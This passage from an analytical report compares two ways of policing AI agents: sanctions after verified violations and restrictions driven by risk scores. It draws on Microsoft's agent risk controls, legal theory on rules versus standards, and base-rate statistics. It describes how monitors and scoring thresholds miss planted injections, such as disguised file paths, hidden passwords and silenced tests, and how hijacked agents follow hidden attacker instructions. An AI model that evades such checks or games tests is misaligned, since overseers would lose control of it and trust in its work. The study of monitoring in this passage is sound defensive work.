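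A program can also lose points because of another program. When the antenna program loses 18 points, a program that relies on its recommendations loses half as many and falls from 95 to 86. Programs two steps away lose a quarter as many. This is reasonable, since bad recommendations may have affected the second program's output. But a system that required verified violations could not penalize the second program, because it has breached nothing itself.

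Sharma and colleagues call their formulas and thresholds "illustrative". They simulated how warnings spread between companies, which leaves open whether a tool with a low score is more likely to cause harm.

### Microsoft's agent risk levels

Microsoft already sells a version of this approach to companies that run their own agents. Entra, its service for managing accounts and access, gives each agent an identity, works out a baseline for its normal activity and rates its risk as low, medium or high. Microsoft lists six detections that can contribute to the rating:

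- The agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky.
- Its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

As of May 2026, all six were "offline" detections, meaning Entra calculates them after the event, so an agent could finish a short attack before its rating changed. The detection about risky users resembles the telecom scheme's penalty for dependent tools, because someone else's behavior can raise an agent's rating.

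A risk rating restricts an agent only if a policy acts on it. Microsoft warns that without such a policy, Entra can record an agent as high risk and keep issuing it access tokens, the short-lived digital passes an agent needs each time it uses a company resource. A policy managed by Microsoft blocks high-risk agents automatically, and a company can add a stricter one that also blocks medium-risk agents. Neither kind of policy protects everything by default, because some agents have a separate user account for email and calendars, which a policy limited to agent identities does not cover.

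For companies that write their own policy, Microsoft provides a template that starts in report-only mode. Entra logs which agents the policy would have blocked but lets them continue. This is an easy way to look for wrongful restrictions before they do any harm, and AGENTCAP could have tested its decay rate in a similar way.

Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* tells administrators that "legitimate agents are unaffected" by the policy, but gives no error rate. The claim seems too strong. If the small firm's agent ran on Entra and gathered quotes before the busy season, it might sign in far more often than usual and open files it had never needed before, which would match two of the six detections.

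### The October 2026 controls

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that are more graduated than blocking every high-risk agent. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes Dynamic Agent Risk, which gives each agent a continuously updated score. The score draws on Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools, and it rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended.

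A second feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, restricts the agent as the score rises. It might first limit the agent to read-only access. It can also hold higher-impact actions until a verified human approves them, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the agent's software. A marketplace might take much the same steps after a verified violation.

A third feature, Dynamic Permissions, limits what an agent can access even before its score rises. An agent gets only the access it needs for one task, only for as long as the task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for. This limits the harm when the score is wrong. If the purchasing agent can only message five suppliers this afternoon, a hijacker who escapes detection can defraud five suppliers at most.

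A change in the score can also prompt an investigation by other AI agents, which Microsoft calls Guardian Agents. Riley reports that Guardian Agents can recommend containment or impose it themselves, under rules that people set. An agent may therefore lose access without any human reviewing its case.

Much of this is new. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November, at its annual Ignite conference, that Dynamic Agent Risk was moving to preview, which lets customers try a feature before its full release. Administrators can see the score in four Microsoft products. By the time of the announcement, companies had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing them.

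Microsoft does not appear to have published any accuracy figures for the agent score. In its Ignite announcement about Perception, a set of security agents, Microsoft (2026) said that its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue. That figure measures how many alerts the agent can work through, not how often its verdicts are right or how well the risk score identifies harmful agents. If the score wrongly put even one in 1,000 of those 50 million agents in the high-risk band, about 50,000 harmless agents could lose access.

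### Probability or index

A risk score can be a calibrated probability or an index. A probability is calibrated if the events it predicts happen as often as it implies. For example, about 20% of the agents given a 20% chance of causing a loss in the next 30 days go on to cause one. An index is a number that rises as an agent appears riskier. It may rank agents correctly, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of anything, and an agent at 60 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one at 30.

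AGENTCAP's trust score is an index from 0 to 1, not the probability that an agent is harmless. If it were that probability, the starting value of 0.8 would mean that one in five new agents is harmful. On the marketplace from the first section, where 10 of 1,000 agents are harmful, the starting value would have to be 0.99.

A calibrated score would also react to anomalies differently. Suppose that a harmful agent produces an anomaly on 20% of its calls and a harmless one on 1%. Each anomaly is then 20 times as likely from a harmful agent, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the agent is harmful by 20. Those odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 20 to 99 after one anomaly, a probability of 17%. If harmless agents produce anomalies on 10% of their calls, each anomaly only doubles the odds. (Both calculations assume that one anomaly doesn't make the next more likely.)

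| Anomalies in a row | AGENTCAP trust score | Chance the agent is harmful, if harmless agents err on 1% of calls | The same, if they err on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.560 | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.392 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.274 | 99% | 7% |

AGENTCAP isolates the agent after the third anomaly in both cases. This is almost certainly right in the first case, but in the second, about 93% of the agents isolated at that point would be harmless. The trust score is 0.274 in both, so an administrator could not tell from the score which case applied.

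With a calibrated probability, a platform can also calculate where to set its threshold. If a wrongful restriction costs *c* and a harmful agent left alone costs *h*, restriction is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *c*/(*c* + *h*). If a wrongful suspension costs the small firm $500 and an undetected hijacking costs suppliers $9,500, the marketplace should restrict an agent once the probability passes 5%. That happens after one anomaly in the first case and after three in the second. A platform can't do this calculation with an index. The telecom thresholds of 70, 50 and 20 were chosen to space the levels out and leave room for recovery, without regard to the cost of either mistake.

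Companies sometimes describe security scores as probabilities, as Microsoft's *What are risk detections?* does when it defines sign-in risk for human users. A person's sign-in is a fairly well-defined event, because either the account's owner made it or somebody else did. It's harder to specify what an agent's score should predict. A probability needs a stated event and period, and drifting from what the user intended could mean anything from a clumsy search to theft.

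Outsiders often can't check which signals go into a score. In a May 2026 discussion hosted by Microsoft (2026), an employee explained that the company's data-protection product compares an agent's activity with baselines and "policy-defined indicators", then combines the signals into a score. A customer then asked what the indicators were and whether they were documented.

Even with a clear definition, calibration needs many confirmed outcomes, and these are scarce. If 1% of agents are harmful, a group of 1,000 contains about ten harmful ones, too few to reliably tell a true rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. Agents also change when their developers update the underlying model, so last year's outcomes may be a bad guide to this year's behavior. Restrictions also hide evidence, because once a platform has isolated an agent, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, and the designers may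 count the absence of harm as a success for the score.

A platform could still calibrate an index gradually. It would record each agent's score, investigate a random sample from every band, including agents it had not sanctioned, and publish the share that turned out to be harmful. If reviewers examined 500 agents with trust scores below 0.3 and found 35 harmful ones, the platform would know that an agent in that band has roughly a 7% chance of being harmful, at least for now. But the reviewers would have to establish what each of the 500 agents did. At half an hour per case, that would take 250 hours of the investigative work that the score is supposed to save.

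## What do theories of rules and standards say about the choice?

Legal scholars have studied a similar trade-off, between rules and standards, for decades. A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before people act, such as "no order above $5,000". A standard is one whose content a decision-maker settles afterwards, such as "purchasing agents must act reasonably". Verified violations and risk scores can each be defined by a rule or a standard, so the legal distinction doesn't correspond directly to the choice between them. The theory is still useful because many of the costs it describes depend on when a platform settles the content, whichever trigger it uses.

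### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply and to predict. A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), illustrates this with water pollution. A rule might list banned substances, which requires studying each one. A standard might ban "hazardous" releases without those studies, but then every company has to guess what a court will call hazardous, and every court has to work it out.

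Suppose the online marketplace from the earlier sections wants to control how purchasing agents send bulk messages. A detailed rule costs $200,000 to write, mostly for research into normal traffic, and $50 per case to apply, because a reviewer only has to check the log. A standard that bans "unreasonable" messaging costs $20,000 to write and $500 per case, because the reviewer has to find out why the agent sent the messages. For *n* cases, the rule costs 200,000 + 50*n* and the standard costs 20,000 + 500*n*. At 400 cases, each costs $220,000. With 100 cases, the standard costs $70,000 and the rule $205,000. With 5,000 cases, the standard costs about $2.5 million and the rule $450,000.

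This works only if the cases are alike. One rule can cover 5,000 disputes about message volume, but if the disputes were about different things, they would need many rules, most of which would rarely apply. Kaplow would therefore write rules for the waste that thousands of dry cleaners produce and leave rarely used chemicals to a standard.

The marketplace should also count the decisions that never lead to a dispute. If 1,000 firms would each spend $20 reading the rule or $300 on advice about the standard, the rule saves them $280,000 in total. That is more than the extra $180,000 the rule cost to write, so the rule is cheaper overall even if no case ever arises. But many small firms would probably guess instead of paying for advice. Some would hold back harmless messages, and others would send messages that the marketplace later punished.

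Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, objects that lawmakers rarely have the numbers this analysis needs. A legislature that had studied a problem well enough to estimate all these costs might as well write the rule. If it settles for rough guesses, it must decide how much effort to spend on them, which is the same kind of problem. Posner adds that courts and legislatures mostly imitate earlier law instead of calculating.

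The objection is weaker here because the marketplace has records of past disputes and only needs to predict whether it will have more or fewer than 400 cases. If it expects 5,000 and gets only 500, the rule is still cheaper. A bigger worry is that agents change quickly. A rule that needs a $200,000 rewrite every year must save at least that much every year to be worthwhile. Kaplow accepts that expected changes make rules less valuable, but points out that tax codes are detailed and useful even though legislatures often revise them.

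### Detail is separate from timing

A common complaint about rules is that they prohibit some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. The $5,000 limit penalises a harmless order for a $5,100 freezer but allows twenty $400 orders for goods that don't exist. A reviewer who asked whether the agent acted reasonably could judge both cases correctly.

Kaplow replies that this comparison confuses how detailed a command is with when someone decides its content. The marketplace could write a more detailed rule, with an $8,000 limit for equipment from long-standing suppliers and a $2,000 weekly limit on payments to each new supplier. It would allow the freezer, and it would catch the fake orders if they all went to one new supplier. Standards can also be crude in practice, since a reviewer with half an hour per case may look at little besides the size of the order. Kaplow notes that tax codes are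 far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax was appropriate.

The complaint therefore applies mainly to simple rules. It still has some force when rule-writers don't foresee the conduct at all, as with Claude's false homicide tip. Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for such unusual events, because listing them all in advance would take too much work.

Detail also takes effort, and it improves behavior only if the people affected learn it. For example, a firm's owner probably won't read 300 pages of purchasing terms. But software can check an order against thousands of conditions almost instantly, so detail that would be useless for people may work well for agents. A published rule also helps people who want to evade it, a problem Kaplow mentions in connection with tax. A fraudster who knows about the $2,000 limit can split the fake orders among several new suppliers.

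### Either trigger can be a rule or a standard

The two distinctions cross, which gives four combinations:

| Trigger | Rule: content fixed beforehand | Standard: content settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verified violation | A reviewer finds that the agent placed an order above $5,000 | A reviewer finds that the agent "acted unreasonably" |
| Risk score | A published formula gives the agent a score beyond a fixed threshold | A secret, changing formula gives the agent a score beyond a threshold the platform can move |

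A published formula with a fixed threshold is a complex rule. The telecom penalty score in the previous section is close to one, because anyone who knows its five penalties, weights and thresholds can work out much of what would make a tool lose its access. AGENTCAP's formula is just as exact, but an operator who knows it can't predict the result unless the platform defines in advance what counts as an anomaly.

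A secret score can also become more like a rule over time. Kaplow treats a standard as nearly a rule if everyone knows the court will rely on a particular study, because people can then predict the outcome. If operators learn from experience that sending more than 500 messages a day always leads to read-only access, they can stay within that limit even though the marketplace never published it.

In Kaplow's analysis, standards are hard to predict and expensive to apply. A secret score is also hard to predict, but it costs the platform almost nothing per case. The marketplace can avoid the $500 review, while the firms still bear the cost of uncertainty through cancelled orders and excessive caution. A platform that looks only at its own budget might choose a secret score when a published rule would cost everyone less in total. Kaplow mentions a similar worry about regulators, who may care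 more about their own costs than about the costs to those they regulate.

How much unpredictability matters also depends on the purpose of the restriction. Kaplow mostly analyses laws that influence people through the threat of a later penalty, so it matters a great deal whether people can predict the penalty. Licences and injunctions control future behavior directly, so accuracy in the individual case is more valuable and knowing the details in advance may matter less.

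Using a risk score to restrict a dangerous agent is more like a licensing decision. Limiting a hijacked agent to read-only access stops it from sending fake invoices, even if nobody knew which signals would trigger the restriction. But an honest firm whose agent loses access for a week would have liked to know beforehand how to avoid that, and it may also have a right to an explanation.

A published rule can also reveal that a platform is failing to enforce its terms. If firms see $6,200 orders go unpunished, they learn that they can ignore the $5,000 limit. If a burst of messages goes unpunished under an "unreasonable conduct" standard, firms can't tell whether the marketplace approved of it or never looked. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that this uncertainty can lead people to comply with a standard even when the state is too weak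 to enforce it. A secret score might have the same effect until operators had tested it a few times.

### Punishing dangerous acts or waiting for harm

A platform also has to decide how early to step in. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) compares stopping an act beforehand, punishing the act whether or not it causes harm, and punishing only when harm occurs. A platform that sanctions verified violations can do either of the last two. The marketplace could penalise an operator for running an agent without a spending cap, or only after a supplier loses money.

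An operator's wealth affects whether penalizing it only for the losses it causes is enough to deter it. Suppose an operator saves $50 by skipping a safety check, which creates a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss for a supplier. The expected loss is $100, so the operator should do the check. If the operator pays only when the loss occurs, it faces a 10% chance of losing whatever it has, up to $1,000. It needs at least $500 in assets for the expected penalty to offset the $50 saving. If the marketplace instead charges $100 every time an operator skips the check, the penalty deters even an operator with only $50.

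This is a good argument for acting before harm occurs when operators are poor or could easily disappear. The $50 figure holds only if the marketplace catches every skipped check. If it catches half, the operator needs at least $100 in assets, which is still far less than $500.

Restrictions based on a risk score are a form of prevention. Shavell's basic model includes only one act, but a more detailed version could let officials prevent a shooting after someone brandishes a gun. The burst of 900 messages is a similar warning sign, though it is much weaker evidence of what will happen next.

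Shavell thinks the authorities should tend to wait if the people they regulate know more about the danger, and step in early if they know more themselves. On the Thursday of the burst, the firm knows whether it is collecting quotes. The marketplace may know that 30 other agents sent similar bursts just before they sent fake invoices. Neither has the other's information, so the simplest response may be for the marketplace to contact the firm. Shavell similarly argues that the state might not need to ban a carcinogenic insecticide if it could easily warn the people using it.

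Waiting for harm before punishing usually costs less to administer, because most dangerous behavior causes no harm. Shavell guesses that punishing all dangerous behavior that could lead to accidents would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as accident law handles now. Prevention can be even more expensive. Shavell gives the example of putting a police officer in every car to stop the driver from speeding.

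For software agents, though, AGENTCAP's check on every tool call is much like that officer, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But cheap monitoring doesn't make it much easier to judge which acts are dangerous. Shavell observes that safety regulators tend to deal with conduct they can judge confidently, such as running a hotel without sprinklers, and avoid details such as how much wood the hotel keeps in its basement. Similarly, the marketplace can safely prohibit using another firm's credentials, but it is harder to judge whether an unusual number of messages is dangerous.

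### When only the operator knows the cost of compliance

Kaplow's comparison is mostly about what it costs to find and communicate the right requirement. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) adds the problem that the right requirement may depend on how expensive it is to comply, which only the regulated firms know.

Suppose the marketplace is considering requiring a person to confirm every order above $1,000. Confirmation prevents $100 in losses per firm each month. It costs $40 a month at firms with an office manager and $200 at firms without one. Ideally, only the firms with an office manager would confirm orders, but in the model the regulator has to set one requirement for everyone. Confirmation produces a monthly net gain of $60 at each low-cost firm and a net loss of $100 at each high-cost firm. The requirement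 is therefore worthwhile only if more than 62.5% of firms have low costs, which the marketplace has to guess.

Under a standard, the marketplace would tell firms to take due care with large orders and then watch what they did. If most of them added confirmation, it could infer that confirmation cost them little and make it compulsory. Some firms would guess the eventual requirement wrong and have to pay to change their systems. Kotowski and colleagues find that standards become more attractive when the regulator is very uncertain about costs and when firms can adjust cheaply.

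The method works less well if one firm is large enough to influence the result. In the paper's banking example, a bank can deliberately hold too little capital, knowing that a late change would be expensive. The regulator then decides that a strict requirement is no longer worth enforcing. A rule avoids this problem because the regulator commits before the bank acts.

AI agents may cost little to adjust, since adding a confirmation step could just mean changing a setting. That favours a standard. But the firms on the marketplace may be less independent than they look, because most agents depend on a few developers. If one developer turned confirmation off by default, the marketplace might mistake that developer's strategy for evidence that thousands of small firms had each found confirmation too expensive.

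A fee would avoid some of this guesswork. If the marketplace charged $100 a month to firms that didn't confirm large orders, firms with an office manager would spend $40 on confirmation and the others would pay the fee. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a tax can sort firms in this way. But the marketplace would have to put a price on the risk, and the fee would do little to stop an operator who intended to commit fraud.

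### Machine-written commands

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and prediction software would translate it into a huge catalogue of specific commands, which they call micro-directives. Each command would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. People would receive the command that fits their situation, such as a speed limit based on the weather and the driver's record. The purchasing agent might receive permission to spend up to $3,200 with a certain supplier before noon.

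Limits that change frequently seem more practical for AI agents than for people, because an agent can receive a new spending limit with every request, while a driver can't keep track of a new speed limit every few seconds. Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions already do part of this by giving an agent access for one task at a time.

Micro-directives would also connect the two triggers. A prediction would set the spending limit, and a reviewer could verify from the log that the agent had exceeded it. But if the marketplace lowers the limit because the firm looks risky, it has already restricted the agent on the basis of a prediction, so the problems with calibrating scores remain. Somebody also has to choose the software's goal, because software that only had to minimise fraud could set every spending limit to zero.

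Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, replies that such laws could harm legal values even if the predictions were highly accurate. A simple algorithm that considers the hour, three kinds of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving record produces 1,080 possible speed limits. Robinson argues that tailoring on this scale can undermine equality before the law, make the law less certain, and restrict people's freedom because of past choices that may have nothing to do with the present one.

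These objections apply to operators more than to their agents. Two firms might place identical $4,000 orders and find that only one had permission. A firm might plan its stock around a $5,000 limit and discover when ordering that the limit had dropped to $3,200. It could also lose access because other firms using the same accounting software had been hacked. A platform could reduce the uncertainty by promising a day's notice before lowering a limit, but a hijacker could then use the higher limit for that day.

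A second critique, *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, questions whether programmers can translate most legal rules into code, because code is meant to remove the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language often needs. This is a bigger problem for a standard such as "act reasonably" than for a spending limit, which is already a number.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts, by contrast, that computers will make standards more attractive instead of replacing them. If software can search past decisions and predict how a court will rule, people can cope better with a vague command. In the messaging example, suppose AI reviewers cut the cost of applying the standard from $500 to $80 per case. The break-even point would rise from 400 cases to 6,000. But if AI also cut the cost of writing the rule from $200,000 to $30,000, the break-even point would fall to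 about 333. Whether better technology favours rules or standards therefore depends on which costs fall most.

### Differences between people and AI agents

The argument that frequent, similar conduct favours rules applies well to AI agents, which may repeat the same action millions of times. The distinction between detail and timing also applies well, because it doesn't depend on who is acting. Shavell's point about limited assets applies to operators much as it does to other businesses.

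Other parts of the theory assume that the same person learns the law, decides what to do and bears the penalty. With an AI agent, these roles are often separate. A developer trains the model, the firm writes the instructions, the agent places the order, and the firm loses access. A clear rule improves the agent's behavior only if it reaches the agent and the agent follows it. Reading the rule may take the agent almost no effort, but an attacker's hidden instruction can still make it break the rule. A cap built into the checkout software would work whether or not the agent followed the rule. The theory also often treats deterrence as the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. That may describe a firm reasonably well, but not necessarily the agent it runs.

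Many cases of misconduct by AI agents can also have the same cause. If a faulty update makes many agents misread message limits in the same way, a reviewer can investigate one agent thoroughly and then check that the others have the same fault. Suppose that only four faults explain all 400 messaging cases, and that matching a case to a known fault costs $50. The standard would then cost $41,800, compared with $220,000 for the rule. The break-even calculation should therefore include the number of distinct faults as well as the number of cases.

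The speed of AI agents partly offsets this advantage. A standard gives little guidance until somebody decides the first case, and Kaplow counts that delay as one of the drawbacks of waiting for precedent. A person sending unwanted messages to suppliers by hand might send a few hundred before a reviewer responds, while agents sharing the same fault could send millions. A platform that applies a standard to AI agents therefore has a stronger reason to allow interim rate limits than a court that applies one to people.

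## Given the same evidence, which method makes more mistakes?

An interim rate limit still needs a trigger. A platform usually has to base that decision on several signals about an agent, any of which can mislead. A risk score adds the signals together, so good ones can offset bad ones. A violation check tests each requirement separately, and one clear breach is enough. The two methods can therefore lead to different decisions about the same agent from the same logs.

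A score never has to make more mistakes than a rule that uses the same signals, because its designer can set it to reproduce the rule's decisions. But designers often set scores differently, and those scores can make more mistakes. A reviewer who investigates a possible violation also tends to collect more evidence, such as the owner's explanation, so the two methods may soon be using different evidence.

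### How a clean signal offsets a bad one

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares two ways of deciding whether an AI agent may take an action. A strict rule blocks the action if any mandatory check fails or returns no result. A score-based rule blocks it if a weighted sum of risk signals reaches a threshold. The strict rule resembles sanctioning after a verified violation, at least for requirements that software can check, but it blocks a single action and doesn't restrict the agent afterwards.

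Zabolotnii cites an example score from a software vendor's introductory documentation. The score is the sum of three weighted probabilities, and a message is quarantined if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, which is too low for quarantine or even for review. In another guide, the same vendor checks each hazard separately, so it evidently knows how to avoid this problem.

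Averages can hide a failure in the same way. If an agent scores 95 out of 100 on nine tests and 0 on security, its average is 85.5, which looks good. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, combines ten scores with unequal weights, but to prevent this problem it caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other components scores 29.9 or less.

Zabolotnii proves exactly when a weighted sum stops allowing such offsets, for signals that are either clean (0) or bad (1). The weights and the threshold are positive, and the strict rule reads the same signals, so it blocks an action if any of them is bad. Each signal must also be the only bad one in at least one case. The two rules then agree on every case if, and only if, the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof considers three situations:

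- If every signal is clean, the total is 0, which is below the threshold. Both rules allow the action.
- If at least one signal is bad and the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, that one signal is enough to reach the threshold. Both rules block the action.
- If the threshold is higher than some signal's weight, consider a case where only that signal is bad. The total equals its weight, which is too low, so the score allows the action. The strict rule blocks it.

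The vendor's weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so no single signal can reach the 0.6 threshold, and the two smaller ones together reach only 0.55. To match the strict rule, the vendor would have to lower the threshold to 0.25 or less. The telecom penalty score is also far from strict, since no single signal can trigger any action, not even closer monitoring.

### A test with planted faults

Zabolotnii tested both rules on a coding agent that proposes changes to files. The test had 174 constructed cases, 87 harmless and 87 with a planted fault, which Zabolotnii calls an injection. Some injections wrote to a forbidden location through a disguised path, and others hid a password in encoded text or silenced a software test. A correct rule would block 63 of the injections and send the other 24 to a human reviewer.

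| Rule | Let through, of 63 it should have blocked | Let through, of 24 that needed review | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with the vendor's settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score with the best settings, chosen in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The score with the vendor's settings caught only seven injections, all from the one group that could set off two signals at once. It also refused no harmless changes, a small advantage here. The other two rules each refused two harmless files because the password detector wrongly flagged encoded text as a secret.

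With the best settings, the score made the same decision as the strict rule in every case. As the proof predicts, this required a threshold low enough for any one signal to block a change. The zeros in the table somewhat understate the error rate, because Zabolotnii improved the detectors after the first run and then tested them on the same cases. In that first run, the strict rule let through seven of the 24 changes that needed review.

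A fairer test used 124 new cases written by an OpenAI model that was given the policy but not the detectors' code. The strict rule let through 35 of the 79 injections, and so did the tuned score. With the vendor's settings, the score let through 78. Some of the 35 were debatable. Eleven contained placeholder passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, six weakened a test in a way the detectors were not meant to cover, and two got through because of a fault in the test setup. That leaves 16 real failures out of 62, or 26%. These included passwords inside connection addresses, which the detector didn't recognise, and neither way of combining signals can catch an injection that no detector flags.

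All of these cases are synthetic and come from one kind of work, and Zabolotnii designed the checks as well as the experiment. Other researchers can't rerun the original test because the code for the checks is private. The 56 out of 63 therefore shows how badly a score can fail with plausible-looking settings, but not how often real scores fail. The proof doesn't depend on the cases, but it assumes yes-or-no signals and doesn't establish how the rules compare when signals are continuous or noisy.

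### Signals that are sometimes wrong

A noisy detector sometimes fires on harmless agents and sometimes stays silent on harmful ones. Suppose an online marketplace has 10,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful, and three detectors. Each detector fires on 60% of harmful agents and 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the standard ways to combine such yes-or-no reports, which are to act if any detector fires, if all of them fire, or if at least some chosen number do. Applied to the marketplace, they give these results:

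| The marketplace restricts an agent if | Harmful agents restricted, of 100 | Harmless agents restricted, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 94 | 1,412 |
| At least two fire | 65 | 72 |
| All three fire | 22 | 1 |

The top row shows Zabolotnii's strict rule, which wrongly restricts too many harmless agents here. It would be an excellent choice if each detector fired on only one harmless agent in 10,000, because the marketplace would still catch 94 harmful agents and wrongly restrict only three harmless ones. Checking an order log against a $5,000 limit may be that reliable, but guessing an agent's intentions from its message volume surely isn't.

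When detectors are noisy, a clean result from one should be able to offset a flag from another. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that if detectors err independently, the best way to combine their yes-or-no reports is a weighted sum that gives more reliable detectors more weight. In the marketplace example, an agent flagged by only one of the three detectors has a 2% chance of being harmful, because the two clean results are evidence in its favour. The chance is 38% for an agent flagged by two detectors and 95% for one flagged by all three.

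Offsetting therefore makes sense when the signals are evidence about a hidden fact, such as whether a thief has hijacked the purchasing agent. Normal logins make a burst of 900 messages less worrying. But normal behavior shouldn't offset a signal that is itself a breach. If the agent placed a $6,200 order without permission, it exceeded its limit even if its logins had been normal for a month. Many of the injections in Zabolotnii's test were breaches of this kind, which is why the strict rule worked well on them.

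Reducing each signal to yes or no also throws away information. Suppose the agents' daily message volumes look like this:

| Message volume | Share of harmless agents | Share of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 30% |
| Somewhat high | 9% | 20% |
| Extreme | 1% | 50% |

If 1% of agents are harmful, an agent with a somewhat high volume has about a 2% chance of being harmful, and one with an extreme volume has a 34% chance. A detector that fires on anything above normal doesn't distinguish between them, and the agents it flags have an average chance of 7%. The marketplace could make the detector fire only on extreme volumes, but then it wouldn't distinguish somewhat high volumes from normal ones. That distinction matters if the agent has also just changed its bank details. Suppose such changes are 20 times as common among harmful agents as among harmless ones. An agent with a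 somewhat high volume and new bank details then has a 31% chance of being harmful, but the estimate would be 9% if the detector reported only that the volume was not extreme.

A theorem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 generalizes this point. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is harmful than if it is harmless. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) explains that ranking cases by this ratio is optimal. For the marketplace, this means no other rule using the same evidence can catch more harmful agents while restricting the same share of harmless ones, so a yes-or-no rule can at best match this ranking.

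Sensor engineers have reached similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* notes that combining graded reports works better than combining yes-or-no votes, although it needs more data and a better communication channel. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, explain that sensors often send only their decisions because they have limited power and bandwidth. A platform that already stores its agents' logs has much less reason to reduce its evidence to yes-or-no decisions.

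But the theorem holds only if whoever builds the score knows how often each pattern of evidence occurs among harmless agents and among harmful ones. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* calls this an ideal situation, and a platform with a few dozen confirmed cases is far from it. Attackers also change their behavior once they learn which patterns look suspicious. A score with badly guessed weights can do much worse than a simple rule, as the vendor's settings did.

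### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good score produces many false positives if harmful agents are rare. Suppose the same marketplace of 10,000 agents, 100 of them harmful, adopts a score that flags 90% of the harmful agents and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful agents and 495 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. That share would rise to 67% if 1,000 of the agents were harmful, and fall below 2% if only ten were.

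Now suppose a reviewer examines each flagged agent before the marketplace decides whether to restrict it. The reviewer confirms a violation for 90% of the harmful agents and, by mistake, for 2% of the harmless ones. The marketplace then makes 81 correct restrictions and about 10 wrong ones. It misses 19 harmful agents, ten because the score didn't flag them and nine because the reviewer cleared them. The table also includes a marketplace that ignores the score and has the same reviewer examine every agent.

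| Method | Harmful agents restricted | Harmless agents restricted | Harmful agents missed | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 90 | 495 | 10 | 0 |
| Score, then review | 81 | 10 | 19 | 585 |
| Review of every agent | 90 | 198 | 10 | 10,000 |

Reviewing every agent instead of only the flagged ones takes 17 times as many reviews and produces about 20 times as many wrongful restrictions. At a 2% error rate, 9,900 agents yield 198 wrongful restrictions. The base rate is also a problem for adjudication if investigators look into agents without a reason to suspect them.

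Whether the reviews are worth paying for depends on the cost of each mistake. Reviewing the flags avoids 485 wrongful suspensions, which saves $242,500 at the earlier figure of $500 each. It also lets nine more harmful agents through, which costs $85,500 at the earlier figure of $9,500 per undetected hijacking. The marketplace therefore saves $157,000 before paying for the reviews, so reviewing saves money overall if each review costs less than about $268.

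These results depend on generous assumptions. The harmless agents that the score flags are those that look most suspicious, so a reviewer may well wrongly confirm violations for more than 2% of them. At 10%, there would be about 50 wrongful restrictions instead of 10. And if 20 of the 90 flagged harmful agents have not broken any rule yet, an honest reviewer can't confirm a violation for them, and the number of correct restrictions falls from 81 to 63.

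The example also covers only one round of scoring, while a real score updates continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 5% of harmless agents every week, 93% of harmless agents would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, many of the flags probably fall on the same unusual agents, so most harmless agents avoid them, but a firm whose legitimate business looks odd is flagged repeatedly.

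Published tests can hide the effect of the base rate. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), at least 97% of a detector's flags were right, but 87% of the test runs were failures. The paper calculates that far fewer flags would be right at more realistic failure rates. With a setting that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, a quarter of the flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise warns that test scores based on the share of correct flags are a poor guide to performance in actual use. A platform should therefore ask a vendor what share of harmless agents its product flags, then use its own base rate to work out what share of flags would be right.

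### How sure to be before restricting an agent

Restricting an agent that is probably harmless can be reasonable, since the restriction may do little damage and the possible harm may be large. The threshold given earlier for calibrated scores, *c*/(*c* + *h*), comes from comparing the expected losses from the two mistakes. If the agent is harmful with probability *p*, restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of *p* × *h*. The second is larger exactly when *p* exceeds the threshold, which therefore depends on how much damage a mistaken restriction does.

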